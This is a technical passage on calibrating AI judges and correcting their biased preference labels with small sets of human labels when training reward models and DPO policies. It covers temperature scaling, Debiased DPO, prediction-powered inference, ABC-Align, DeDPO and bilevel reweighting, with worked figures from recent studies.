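To find $T$, a developer has people label some of the judge's pairs and picks the value that makes their labels most probable. This minimizes the same Bradley–Terry loss, with the judge's log-odds divided by $T$ as the reward gap and $T$ as the only learned parameter. A value above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5. For the judge above, $T$ is about 3.5.

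| Judge's probability | After scaling ($T = 3.5$) | Best gap, before and after | Weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.94 → 0.84 | 0.90 → 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 → 1.31 | 0.98 → 0.58 |

With soft targets, scaling divides every best gap by 3.5. If a reward model trained on AI labels alone and fitted them exactly, this would change the size of its rewards but not its ranking of any two responses. Scaling matters when the loss also includes human labels, because it puts the best gaps for both sources on the same scale. With confidence weights, scaling also changes the relative weights of AI pairs. A pair at 0.95 confidence had 4.5 times the weight of a pair at 0.60 before scaling and about 7 times afterwards.

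The human labels used to fit the scaling contain mistakes, so the scaled probability estimates how often a human annotator would agree with the judge, not how often the judge is right. This is convenient for a mixed loss because its human pairs contain the same kind of mistakes.

The fit needs few labels. For the judge in the example, 1,000 human labels would put $T$ between about 3.2 and 3.8, within one standard error, and 100 labels would put it between 2.8 and 4.7. Even across the wider range, the scaled value of 0.95 varies only from 0.65 to 0.74. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that their company's judge of mathematical answers reached its best quality with about 100 labels. They also fit a second number, which shifts all the log-odds by a constant. This shift is unnecessary for a judge of preference pairs if the developer averages both orders, because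 swapping the two responses then turns $p$ into exactly $1-p$.

### How well AI judges know their own accuracy

Most recent tests find AI judges overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench's 350 pairs of responses, in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. Each model chose a response from each pair and stated its confidence. The researchers calculated expected calibration error by grouping the judgments by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

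| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 11.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 57.0 |

An accuracy far below 50% on a two-way choice probably means that the scoring counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order of the responses, which would inflate the errors in the lower rows. Calibration mostly improved with accuracy, so stronger judges released since then may do better on questions with checkable answers, though this may not hold for preferences without one.

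The accuracy of the confidence also depends on how the developer obtains it. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 points when it stated a number, 45 when they used its token probabilities, and 47 when they counted how often ten repeated verdicts agreed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested 490 pairs and found that token probabilities were off by 0.27 on average, while probabilities that the judge wrote out were off by 0.12. Where the token probabilities averaged 0.69 for the first response, that response won only 36% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that confidence based on repeated verdicts was too high for Llama judges and too low for two 32-billion-parameter judges based on Qwen, so a developer can't assume which way to correct it.

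Temperature scaling corrects the average level of confidence quite reliably. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a paper on content moderation, a single fitted temperature cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. But dividing by a constant doesn't change how the judgments rank by confidence. If a judge is more confident on the pairs it gets wrong, those pairs still get the highest weights after scaling.

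A single temperature may also not fit all the data. Jin, Wang and colleagues warn in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) that a temperature fitted on one subject doesn't carry over to another. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025), each rated quality of a summary had its own best temperature, and accuracy dropped among the most confident comparisons, which no temperature can fix. Fitting a separate temperature for each subject takes a few hundred human labels per subject.

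Confidence weighting does worst on pairs in which the superficially better response is the worse one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of such pairs. With both response orders averaged, the verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. The margin between a judge's two options scored 0.431 at identifying wrong verdicts, where chance is 0.5. Weighting by that margin would have favoured the errors, and scaling could at best have brought all the weights close to zero.

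Human labels can produce a better signal in that case. Mukherjee and Sitaram used human labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the judge's internal activations as input. A DPO policy trained on labels from a 41-parameter probe reached 78.7% accuracy on 80 test pairs, against 46.3% with the judge's verdicts and 82.5% with human labels. On ordinary HH-RLHF pairs the probe didn't help, and the judges agreed with people only 58% of the time. Afzali and colleagues' 125-million-parameter annotator reached 64% on its own HH-RLHF test, probably because it was trained on labels from the same crowdworkers. Training on labels from the target annotators can matter more than the size of the judge.

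Training on human labels doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence. Afzali and colleagues call their weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but any number can be rescaled to that range. In one of their examples, about evading taxes, the annotator contradicted the human label with a weight of 0.9999, which corresponds to odds of about 20,000 to 1. Yet this type of annotator is wrong on roughly a third of pairs. Training for five passes over the same human labels may have made it overconfident. A developer could check the calibration by comparing the weights with human labels that weren't used to train the annotator.

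### Hard pairs and new responses

Confidence weights shift training toward easy pairs. A pair at $p = 0.95$ has nine times the weight of one at $p = 0.55$. The imbalance in their gradients shrinks as the model learns the easy pairs. The gradient for a pair at 0.95 falls from 0.45 to about 0.04 once the reward gap reaches 3, while an unlearned pair at 0.55 still has a gradient of 0.05. In a single pass over the data, though, the model may have little training left by then.

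Whether a low weight loses useful information depends on why the judge was unsure. Some pairs are real ties. In one of Afzali and colleagues' examples, both responses read "You're welcome.", so it makes sense that a weight of 0.03 nearly removes the human label preferring one of them. In other pairs, the judge lacks the knowledge to tell a sound medical answer from a plausible one, while an expert would have a strong preference. The formula gives both kinds the same low weight. The Google researchers add that moderate confidence often means both responses are good, which can make a pair more informative. When a reward model scores a capable policy, most comparisons are between two good responses.

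It is therefore sensible to have people label the low-confidence pairs. In *Safety-Flag*, withholding the half of decisions a model was least confident in worked better than withholding a random half, and this held for every model tested. Giving the human labels full weight recovers some of what the confidence weight suppresses.

The annotator's confidence also depends on which human labels trained it. The final policy's helpfulness score was 63.6 when those labels were evenly split, and 60.5 when 80% of them concerned harmlessness. With unweighted labels, the score fell slightly more, from 58.9 to 54.8, but those labels came from a less accurate annotator.

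Confidence is least useful when the responses being labeled differ from those the judge was trained or calibrated on. Afzali and colleagues had the annotator label responses that a Qwen 3B policy wrote during training. The policy scored 55.1 on HH-RLHF and 46.2 on TL;DR, against 85.3 and 66.9 when a separate, ready-made reward model supplied the labels. Using the annotator's labels without weights gave scores of 56.3 and 44.1, so the weights made almost no difference. The researchers attribute the failure to the annotator's training on older responses, which differ visibly from the policy's own. Agnihotri and Kapoor found a milder version of this problem with a judge they had calibrated on other models' answers. On problems that their starting model mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. A temperature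 fitted once on old responses can therefore become inaccurate, and refitting it takes a fresh batch of human labels on the current policy's responses.

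## Correcting systematic AI error with a small set of human labels

Temperature scaling changes how confident an AI judge appears, but not which responses it wrongly prefers. AI labels alone can't expose that kind of error. For example, a judge may reward formatting because it goes with quality or because the judge is biased toward formatting itself. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that the judge's comparisons carry no information about how much each reason contributes, so any estimate of their shares comes from the statistical model's assumptions.

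A developer can't assume that one AI judge's bias applies to another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the biases of five language models on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. On a scale where 0 is neutral, a Llama model and two others favoured longer answers by 0.24 to 0.44, Claude favoured shorter ones by 0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Style biased the judges more than position did, by 0.10 to 0.76.

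Measuring an AI judge's bias requires human labels on pairs that the same judge has also labelled. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes Debiased DPO, which uses such pairs to estimate how much the judge's errors change the training loss and then subtracts that amount.

### The loss on shared pairs

Suppose the judge labels $N$ pairs, and both people and the judge label another $n$ pairs, the shared pairs. Let $\ell(y)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair with label $y$, and write $y$ for a human label and $\hat y$ for an AI label. The debiased loss is

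$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\hat y_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{shared pairs}} \bigl[\ell(\hat y_i) - \ell(y_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose the average loss on the AI pairs is 0.60. On the shared pairs, the average is 0.58 with AI labels and 0.66 with human labels. The AI labels understate the loss on the shared pairs by 0.08, so the debiased loss is 0.60 − (0.58 − 0.66) = 0.68. Training recomputes this correction as the model changes.

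The loss is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, even if it favours long answers or picks at random, provided the AI pairs and the shared pairs are random draws from one pool. The average loss with AI labels is then the same on both sets, apart from sampling noise, so the two AI terms cancel in expectation and leave the average loss with human labels.

The judge has to treat the shared pairs and the remaining pairs alike. If it has learned from the human labels on the shared pairs, it will agree with people there more than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who apply the same idea to image generators in *DeDPO*, warn that the correction can shrink to nothing. A developer who trains a small annotator on human labels, as Afzali and colleagues did, therefore needs separate human labels for the shared pairs.

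The AI labels on the shared pairs have a negative weight because their job is to cancel the judge's contribution elsewhere. On a single shared pair, the gradient in the reward gap is

$$\bigl(\sigma(\Delta) - y\bigr) - \bigl(\sigma(\Delta) - \hat y\bigr) = \hat y - y$$

It is zero when the person and the judge agree. When they disagree, it has size 1 and pushes toward the person's choice.

The judge described earlier gives longer answers a probability of 0.7 where people split evenly, so the average target in favour of length on the AI pairs is 0.7. On the pairs that both people and the judge labelled, the human labels average 0.2 lower than the AI labels. Subtracting this difference corrects the target to 0.5. The reward gap that minimises the corrected loss is then 0, whereas the plain loss gives a gap of 0.85.

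The gradient $\hat y - y$ doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so a network that memorises individual pairs can lower the loss without limit, as with the reweighting correction. Each of the $n$ shared pairs also has a weight of $1/n$, while each of the $N$ AI pairs has a weight of $1/N$. With 1,000 shared pairs and 100,000 AI pairs, one human misclick counts 100 times as much as one AI label.

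### Human labels on a different model's responses

The two AI terms cancel only if the shared pairs resemble the AI pairs. Often a developer's human labels cover responses from an older model. Xia and colleagues then multiply the correction on each shared pair by a density ratio:

$$w = \frac{\pi_A(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_A(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\pi_A$ is the model that wrote the responses in the AI-labelled pairs, and $\pi_H$ is the model that wrote those in the human-labelled pairs. If both responses are twice as likely under the newer model as under the older one, the pair gets a weight of four.

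Reweighting makes the correction noisier. Suppose one kind of pair makes up 40% of the AI pairs but only 10% of the shared ones. Those pairs get a weight of 4 and the rest get 0.67. The weighted average is then about as noisy as a plain average over half as many shared pairs. The noise is worse for long responses, because the probability ratio multiplies over every word. If the newer model makes each word 2% more likely on average, the ratio is about 52 for a 200-word response and about 2,750 for a pair of them. A few pairs could then determine the whole correction. The ratio also doesn't adjust for a different mix of prompts, because it covers only the responses.

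The paper's theory assumes that these ratios are bounded. In the main experiments, the researchers drew the shared pairs at random from the AI-labelled pool, which makes the ratio 1, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well the reweighting works.

### Debiased DPO against naive mixing

The researchers simulated an AI judge by flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset at random. They then restored the true labels on a random 20% of the pairs. The baseline was ordinary DPO on this mixture, and the upper limit was an "oracle" trained on all the true labels. The true labels for summaries and dialogue came from people, and those for film reviews came from GPT-4o-mini. In a further dialogue test, a small Qwen model replaced the random flips, and a larger Qwen model stood in for people and judged the results.

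The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks. Temperature controls how randomly the policy picks its words.

| Task | Naive mixture | Debiased DPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
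| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Dialogue with a weak AI judge, temperature 0.1 | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Dialogue with a weak AI judge, temperature 0.7 | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

With random flips, the correction closed 77% to 100% of the gap between the naive mixture and the oracle. With the weak judge, which agreed with the larger model on 62% of pairs, it closed only 53% to 60%. The weak judge is the more relevant test because a flip-rate correction could handle random flips.

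The experiments also lack a policy trained on the 20% of true labels alone, so it is unclear whether the gain over naive mixing comes from the correction or simply from giving the true labels more weight.

The paper's second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), trains the policy without the Bradley–Terry model, raising the probability that people prefer its responses to a reference model's. The judge estimates that probability on fresh responses. The method then corrects the estimate using pairs labeled by both people and the judge, weighted by a density ratio that favors responses the current policy would write. In the theory, errors in the judge and in the density ratio affect the result mainly through their product, so accuracy in one limits the harm from errors in the other.

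DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons on summaries at low temperature, while the same method without the correction won 66.2% and the oracle won 85.3%. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a second estimate from human labels alone, won 77.6%. A language model supplied the "human" labels in this test as well.

### The power parameter

Debiased DPO is closely related to prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few trusted labels with many predictions. The general form puts the human labels first:

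$$L(\lambda) = L_{\text{human}}^{\text{shared}} + \lambda\bigl[L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{AI pairs}} - L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{shared}}\bigr]$$

When the power parameter $\lambda$ is 0, training uses only human labels, and when it is 1, training uses the full correction. The bracketed term averages to zero, so the loss is unbiased for every $\lambda$, and changing $\lambda$ affects only the noise.

The noise reduction depends on how well the judge predicts human labels on individual pairs. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer responses with some feature, using $n$ human labels and unlimited AI labels. People and the judge each split about evenly, and they agree on a share $A$ of pairs. Human labels alone give a variance of $0.25/n$. The full correction gives a variance of $(1-A)/n$, because its noise comes from pairs where the two sources disagree, so it beats human labels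 alone only if the judge agrees with people on more than 75% of pairs. The best $\lambda$ is the correlation between the two labels, $\rho = 2A - 1$, which gives a variance of $0.25(1-\rho^2)/n$.

| Agreement | 1,000 shared pairs at $\lambda = 1$ are worth | Best $\lambda$ | At the best $\lambda$ they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 625 human labels | 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 70% | 833 | 0.4 | 1,190 |
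| 80% | 1,250 | 0.6 | 1,563 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,778 |

Xia and colleagues flipped labels 40% of the time, so those labels agree with the true ones on 60% of pairs, as in the first row of the table. By this calculation, a policy trained on the true labels alone might have done as well as Debiased DPO. But a neural network may gain from the extra text in the AI pairs in ways that one average doesn't capture, so only training that missing baseline could settle the question.

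Protecting against an unknown bias greatly reduces how much the AI labels contribute. In the mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 AI pairs, the AI labels were equivalent to about 43,000 human ones under the earlier flip-rate calculation, which assumed 70% agreement and purely random errors. If the judge also labelled the 45,000 human pairs, the best unbiased correction with the same agreement would make the AI labels equivalent to about 5,800 human ones, but the developer would not need to know the judge's bias.

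### Letting some bias back in

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from this cost. They show that no choice of $\lambda$ can push the variance below a floor proportional to $1/n$, however many AI labels the developer adds, unless the human and AI gradients are perfectly correlated. Their method adds a second parameter, which lets some of the judge's bias into the gradient in return for less noise:

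$$g = a\,g_{\text{human}}^{\text{shared}} + b\,g_{\text{AI}}^{\text{AI pairs}} + (1 - a - b)\,g_{\text{AI}}^{\text{shared}}$$

Setting $a = 1$ gives prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = b$, and $a = 0$, $b = 1$ trains on AI labels alone. The bias of $g$ is $(1-a)$ times the judge's own bias, while $b$ affects only the noise. With many AI pairs, the best value of $a$ is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

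where $B$ is the judge's bias and $S/n$ is the noise that remains after the best unbiased correction. The complement, $1 - a^*$, has the same form as the earlier formula for the best AI share, with $S/n$ in place of the variance of the human labels.

The table compares the methods on the earlier example of 100,000 AI labels with a bias of 0.03, with the added assumption that the judge also labels the human pairs and agrees with people on 70% of them. It gives each method's squared error relative to human labels alone.

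| Human labels | Best AI share, no correction | Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | Best $\lambda$ | Best $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 3,000 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 2.20 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A well-chosen AI share does better than the unbiased correction when human labels are scarce, but worse when there are 10,000 of them. With 1,000 human labels, the two-parameter method benefits mostly from weighting, and with 10,000, mostly from the correction. The benefit also depends on the bias being small. If the bias were 0.1, the error with 1,000 human labels would be 0.78, not far below the unbiased method's 0.84.

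A developer doesn't know $B$ or $S$, so ABC-Align adjusts $a$ and $b$ at every training step to reduce the squared error of the gradient. During training, the developer can measure only the gradient's squared length, not its error. Squared length is an adequate substitute when only $\lambda$ varies, and PP-SSL, an earlier method by Shoham and colleagues, uses it to tune $\lambda$ during training. When $a$ varies, squared length is misleading, because an AI gradient that points against the human one shortens the combined gradient and makes a biased mixture look more accurate.

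Frankel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this overlap. They split the human-labelled batch in half and multiply the human gradient from one half by the human–AI difference from the other, so that the same noise doesn't enter both factors. This takes only one more backward pass over the human-labelled batch, because the human and AI gradients on a shared pair differ only in the label.

### ABC-Align by share of human labels

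In the reward model experiments, the researchers trained only the final scoring layer of Llama 3.2 3B, using the 80,000 Skywork pairs. They kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs as human labels and randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the rest. With 1% human labels and 20% of the other labels flipped, accuracy was 77% for ABC-Align, 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on human labels alone. With 5% flipped, ABC-Align scored higher with 1% human labels than human-only training did with 10%.

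Another test, in which 5% of the labels were human, used real judges instead of flips. Most of the judges were small reward models, which disagreed with people mainly about verbosity and formatting.

| AI judge | Agreement with people | Human labels alone | Plain pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
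| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Plain pooling fell below human-only training once agreement dropped to 66%, as expected with a biased judge. The last row is harder to explain, because ABC-Align gained 5 points from a judge that agrees with people half the time and so provides no information about their preferences. Such labels pull reward gaps toward zero, so they may have helped by acting as a regulariser, as label smoothing does. The Qwen judge also produced a better reward model than the more accurate Llama judge, which suggests that differences of two or three points could be chance.

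In an ablation with 5% human labels and 10% random label flips, the researchers fixed $b = 1 - a$, which removes the AI labels on the shared pairs and leaves an ordinary mixing ratio. The best ratio gave AI labels about 80% of the loss and reached about 69% accuracy, compared with 68% for the adaptive version of ABC-Align, 67% for the best fixed $\lambda$, and 64% for PP-SSL, which tunes $\lambda$ during training. A developer who tried a few mixing ratios could therefore have matched the adaptive method. However, random flips favour weighting because they leave no systematic error to correct. The accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the main test, where ABC-Align reached 77% with fewer human labels and a noisier judge.

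For DPO, Frankel and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama 3.2 3B on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with 10% of the preference labels flipped. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favoured the preferred response.

| Trusted labels | Trusted labels alone | Plain pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

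GPT-4 supplied the trusted labels, so the result is more about combining clean and noisy labels than about human preferences. In a third setting, reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, an answer check replaced human labels. Accuracy rose from 72.1% with 5% of problems checked to 75.2% with 30% checked, and PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower. People did not rate the trained policies in any of the tests.

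### DeDPO in image generation

Pham and colleagues tested the correction on image generators and included a human-only baseline. They used 5,000 image pairs from the FiFA dataset, with human labels on 25% and labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on the rest. The Qwen labels matched human preferences on about 80% of pairs. They scored the results with PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images.

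| Image model | Human labels on 25% | Naive mixture | DeDPO | Human labels on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |

DeDPO performed as well as training on four times as many human labels. On a second dataset, HPDv2, all the DPO variants scored within 0.08 of each other, and the naive mixture scored slightly higher than DeDPO for the smaller model.

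Replacing the Qwen judge with CLIP, an older image-and-text model, helps to explain where DeDPO's gain comes from. CLIP agreed with people on only about 50% of pairs. With its labels, DeDPO scored 22.57 on the larger model, the same as with human labels alone, as the theory predicts for an uninformative judge. On the smaller model it scored 21.90, almost the same as with the Qwen judge, so at least part of the gain on that model doesn't come from information in the AI labels.

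The researchers also fixed the human labels at about 1,200 and increased the AI pairs from 3,000 to 98,000. The naive mixture peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, while DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Adding AI labels gave the judge's systematic errors more weight in the naive mixture, but DeDPO's correction limited their effect.

Pham and colleagues also rewrite their loss as ordinary training with altered targets. A pair without a human label keeps the judge's label. A pair with one gets the target

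$$\hat y + \frac{n + N}{n}\,(y - \hat y)$$

where $n$ is the number of human-labelled pairs and $N$ the number of others. With human labels on 25% of pairs, the multiplier is 4. If the judge rejects a response that a person preferred, the target becomes 4 instead of 1, and in the opposite case it becomes −3. With 1,200 human labels and 98,000 AI pairs, the multiplier is about 83, so every human mistake receives the same amplification.

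### Limits on the saving

According to Frankel and colleagues, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available.

A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model and its judge each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. They differ on 18% of questions, and the judge is wrong on half of those. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is then 0.39, so each human label is worth $1/(1 - 0.39)$, or about 1.6, human labels used alone. At 99% accuracy the figure is 1.96, and it approaches 2 as accuracy approaches 100%.

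The theorem concerns measuring a model's accuracy, but the same arithmetic limits how much AI preference labels can reduce the need for human ones. Halving the number of human labels needed requires a squared correlation of 0.5 between AI and human labels, which means 85% agreement if the labels are evenly split. PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement on summaries would reduce the number by a factor of 1.5.

The other limit is that the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few human labels, and the error in that estimate adds noise. Frankel and colleagues report that Mani and colleagues (2025) showed PPI++, the version of prediction-powered inference that chooses $\lambda$ from the data, can do worse than human labels alone. It helps only if the correlation between human and AI labels exceeds a threshold that depends on $n$.

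The standard formula for this kind of estimate, which assumes normally distributed data, gives a threshold correlation of $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for $n$ shared pairs. With 1,000 shared pairs, the threshold is 0.03, which almost any judge exceeds. With 20, it is 0.24, or 62% agreement. A developer who tunes a separate $\lambda$ for each type of task could easily have that few shared pairs for some of them.

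Both limits apply only to unbiased methods. ABC-Align avoids them by accepting bias, but it also loses the guarantee, because its advantage depends on the judge's bias being small and on estimating that bias well enough.

### Which pairs people should label

The correction assumes that the shared pairs represent the pool, which conflicts with the usual advice to send people the pairs the judge finds hardest. Suppose the judge is unsure about 20% of pairs and shows no length bias on them, but favours longer answers on the 80% where it is confident. If people label only the unsure pairs, the measured bias is zero and the correction leaves the length preference in place. A developer can still oversample the unsure pairs if the weights undo the imbalance. If unsure pairs make up 60% of the shared pairs, each one should have a weight of 1/3 and every other shared pair a weight of 2.

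Oversampling hard pairs for human labelling does little to improve the correction itself. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, and the judge disagrees with people on 10% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, without favouring either side. The best allocation gives hard pairs twice as many human labels as easy ones, but this reduces the variance of the full correction by only 10% compared with an even split. Pham and colleagues likewise found little gain from weights that vary between pairs, and they usually draw the pairs for human labelling uniformly from the pool.

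*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) studies which pairs the judge should label and finds that selecting pairs can expose biases that had cancelled out. For example, a judge might favour longer answers by 0.2 in casual chat and shorter ones by 0.2 in technical questions. In an even mixture, its average length bias is zero. If a selection rule scores technical pairs as more informative and makes them 90% of the sample, the judge favours shorter answers by 0.16 on average. Calibrating the judge on the original mixture would not have revealed this bias.

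Du and colleagues jointly fit human preferences and the AI judge's deviations from them. Their selection rule favours pairs that remain informative about human preferences after accounting for those deviations, and gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. The policy's estimated loss, relative to a reference fitted to other human votes, was 29% lower than with a similar rule that ignores the judge's deviations, and 59% lower than with random selection. Accuracy at predicting held-out human choices was nearly the same for all three methods, at 58.27%, 58.21% and 58.22% respectively.

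Developers can also use human labels to test for a particular bias before correcting anything. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proposes using a few trusted labels on each combination of judge, feature and task to check whether the assumed split between quality and bias holds there. Its other design uses paired renderings, presumably the same content in two formats, so any preference between them must come from the formatting.

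## Weights learned from a small trusted set

A developer with a few hundred or a few thousand reliable human-labelled pairs, called a trusted set, can use them to choose the weights in the training loss. The reward model trains on the whole pool of human and AI pairs, and the developer adjusts each pair's weight so that the trained model predicts the trusted labels better. Subtracting an AI judge's bias requires pairs that both people and the judge have labelled, but this method doesn't need the judge to label the trusted pairs. The trusted pairs can also cover a different subject from the pool.

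### The inner and outer loops

This is a case of bilevel optimization, which nests one training problem inside another. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on pair $i$ of a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and let $L_T$ be its average loss on the trusted set. The problem is

$$\min_w \; L_T\bigl(\theta^*(w)\bigr) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

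The inner loop trains the reward model with the weights held fixed. The outer loop changes the weights to lower the loss on the trusted set. A developer who tries five mixing ratios and keeps the best one on held-out human pairs is solving this problem with a single weight. Trial and error is impractical with a separate weight for each of 100,000 pairs, so the outer loop needs a gradient.

The gradient is easiest to see for a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. The step changes $\theta$ by $-\eta \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i$, so raising $w_i$ slightly changes the trusted loss at the rate

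$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla L_T \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

A pair should gain weight when its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, because training on the pair then lowers that loss too.

Suppose the length-biased judge gives hard labels, and 70% of them favour the longer answer on pairs where people split evenly. A reward model that has fitted these labels predicts 0.7 for the longer answer. The trusted labels average 0.5, so the gradient of their loss with respect to the reward gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A label for the longer answer has a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which has the opposite sign, so the outer loop lowers its weight. A label for the shorter answer has a gradient of 0.7, which has the same sign, so its weight rises.

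This calculation doesn't use the label's source. A person's correct label favoring a longer answer loses weight just as the judge's does, because the pool already has too many labels favoring longer answers. A learned weight therefore measures how useful a label is given the rest of the pool, not how reliable it is.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out where the weights end up under ideal conditions. Let $q$ be the share of labels in the pool that favour the first response, and $p$ the share among clean labels. If labels for the first response have weight $g^+$ and the others have weight $g^-$, the best reward gap is

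$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

Qu and colleagues prove that the outer loop chooses weights that bring this gap to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the gap that clean labels would give. With $q = 0.7$ and $p = 0.5$, a label for the longer answer gets 3/7 the weight of one for the shorter answer. A source weight multiplies both kinds of label equally, so it leaves the gap at 0.85 wherever the judge supplies all the labels.

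The theorem assumes that the model can set the gap for every pair independently, and that every pair has some chance of appearing in the trusted set. Neither assumption holds for a neural network with a few hundred trusted pairs. The weights must also be positive, so they can only rebalance existing labels. If the judge always picked the longer answer, no labels would favor shorter answers, and the developer would have to reverse some labels or collect new ones.

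### DORM and its starting weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, a study from Georgia Tech and Amazon, apply bilevel optimization to reward models. They start from a guess about which examples are useful and then refine it on the trusted set. To make the guess, they run the reward model several times on the same example, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off. The variance of the predictions is the uncertainty $u$. The disagreement $d$ is the distance between the average prediction and the label, divided by the range of the predictions. The starting weight is

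$$w^0 = e^{\,u - \gamma d}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The formula favours examples that the model is unsure about, on the theory that it has most to learn from them, and penalises labels that contradict a confident prediction, because they may be wrong. Afzali and colleagues' confidence weight pushes the other way on uncertain pairs, but it measures the judge's doubt about its own label. DORM measures the doubt of the reward model in training.

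The researchers tested whether the formula separates hard examples from mislabelled ones. They used 1,000 examples where the human scores for the two responses were close, and another 1,000 where they had added random noise to the scores. The hard examples averaged 0.23 for uncertainty and 0.34 for disagreement, while the noisy ones averaged 0.14 and 0.62. With $\gamma = 1$, these averages give a weight of 0.90 for the hard examples and 0.62 for the noisy ones. The test covers only random noise. With systematic errors, the penalty could suppress correct labels, as probably happened with Dr. DPO.

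Refining the weights takes two copies of the reward model, one trained on the weighted pool alone and the other on the weighted pool plus the trusted set. If the second copy has a higher loss than the first on some part of the pool, the trusted labels are pulling the model away from the labels there, and that part loses weight. A penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. This method needs only ordinary gradients, and an epoch took about 3.5 hours instead of 2.4.

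The formulas allow a weight for every example, but to save computation Zhang and colleagues gave each of their five datasets a single weight. They also trained on ratings rather than preference pairs. Their model, built on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, predicts scores from 0 to 4 for 12 qualities and was trained with a squared-error loss. The pool had 50,000 examples and the trusted set had 3,500. The baselines without an outer loop also trained on the trusted examples, which makes the comparison fairer.

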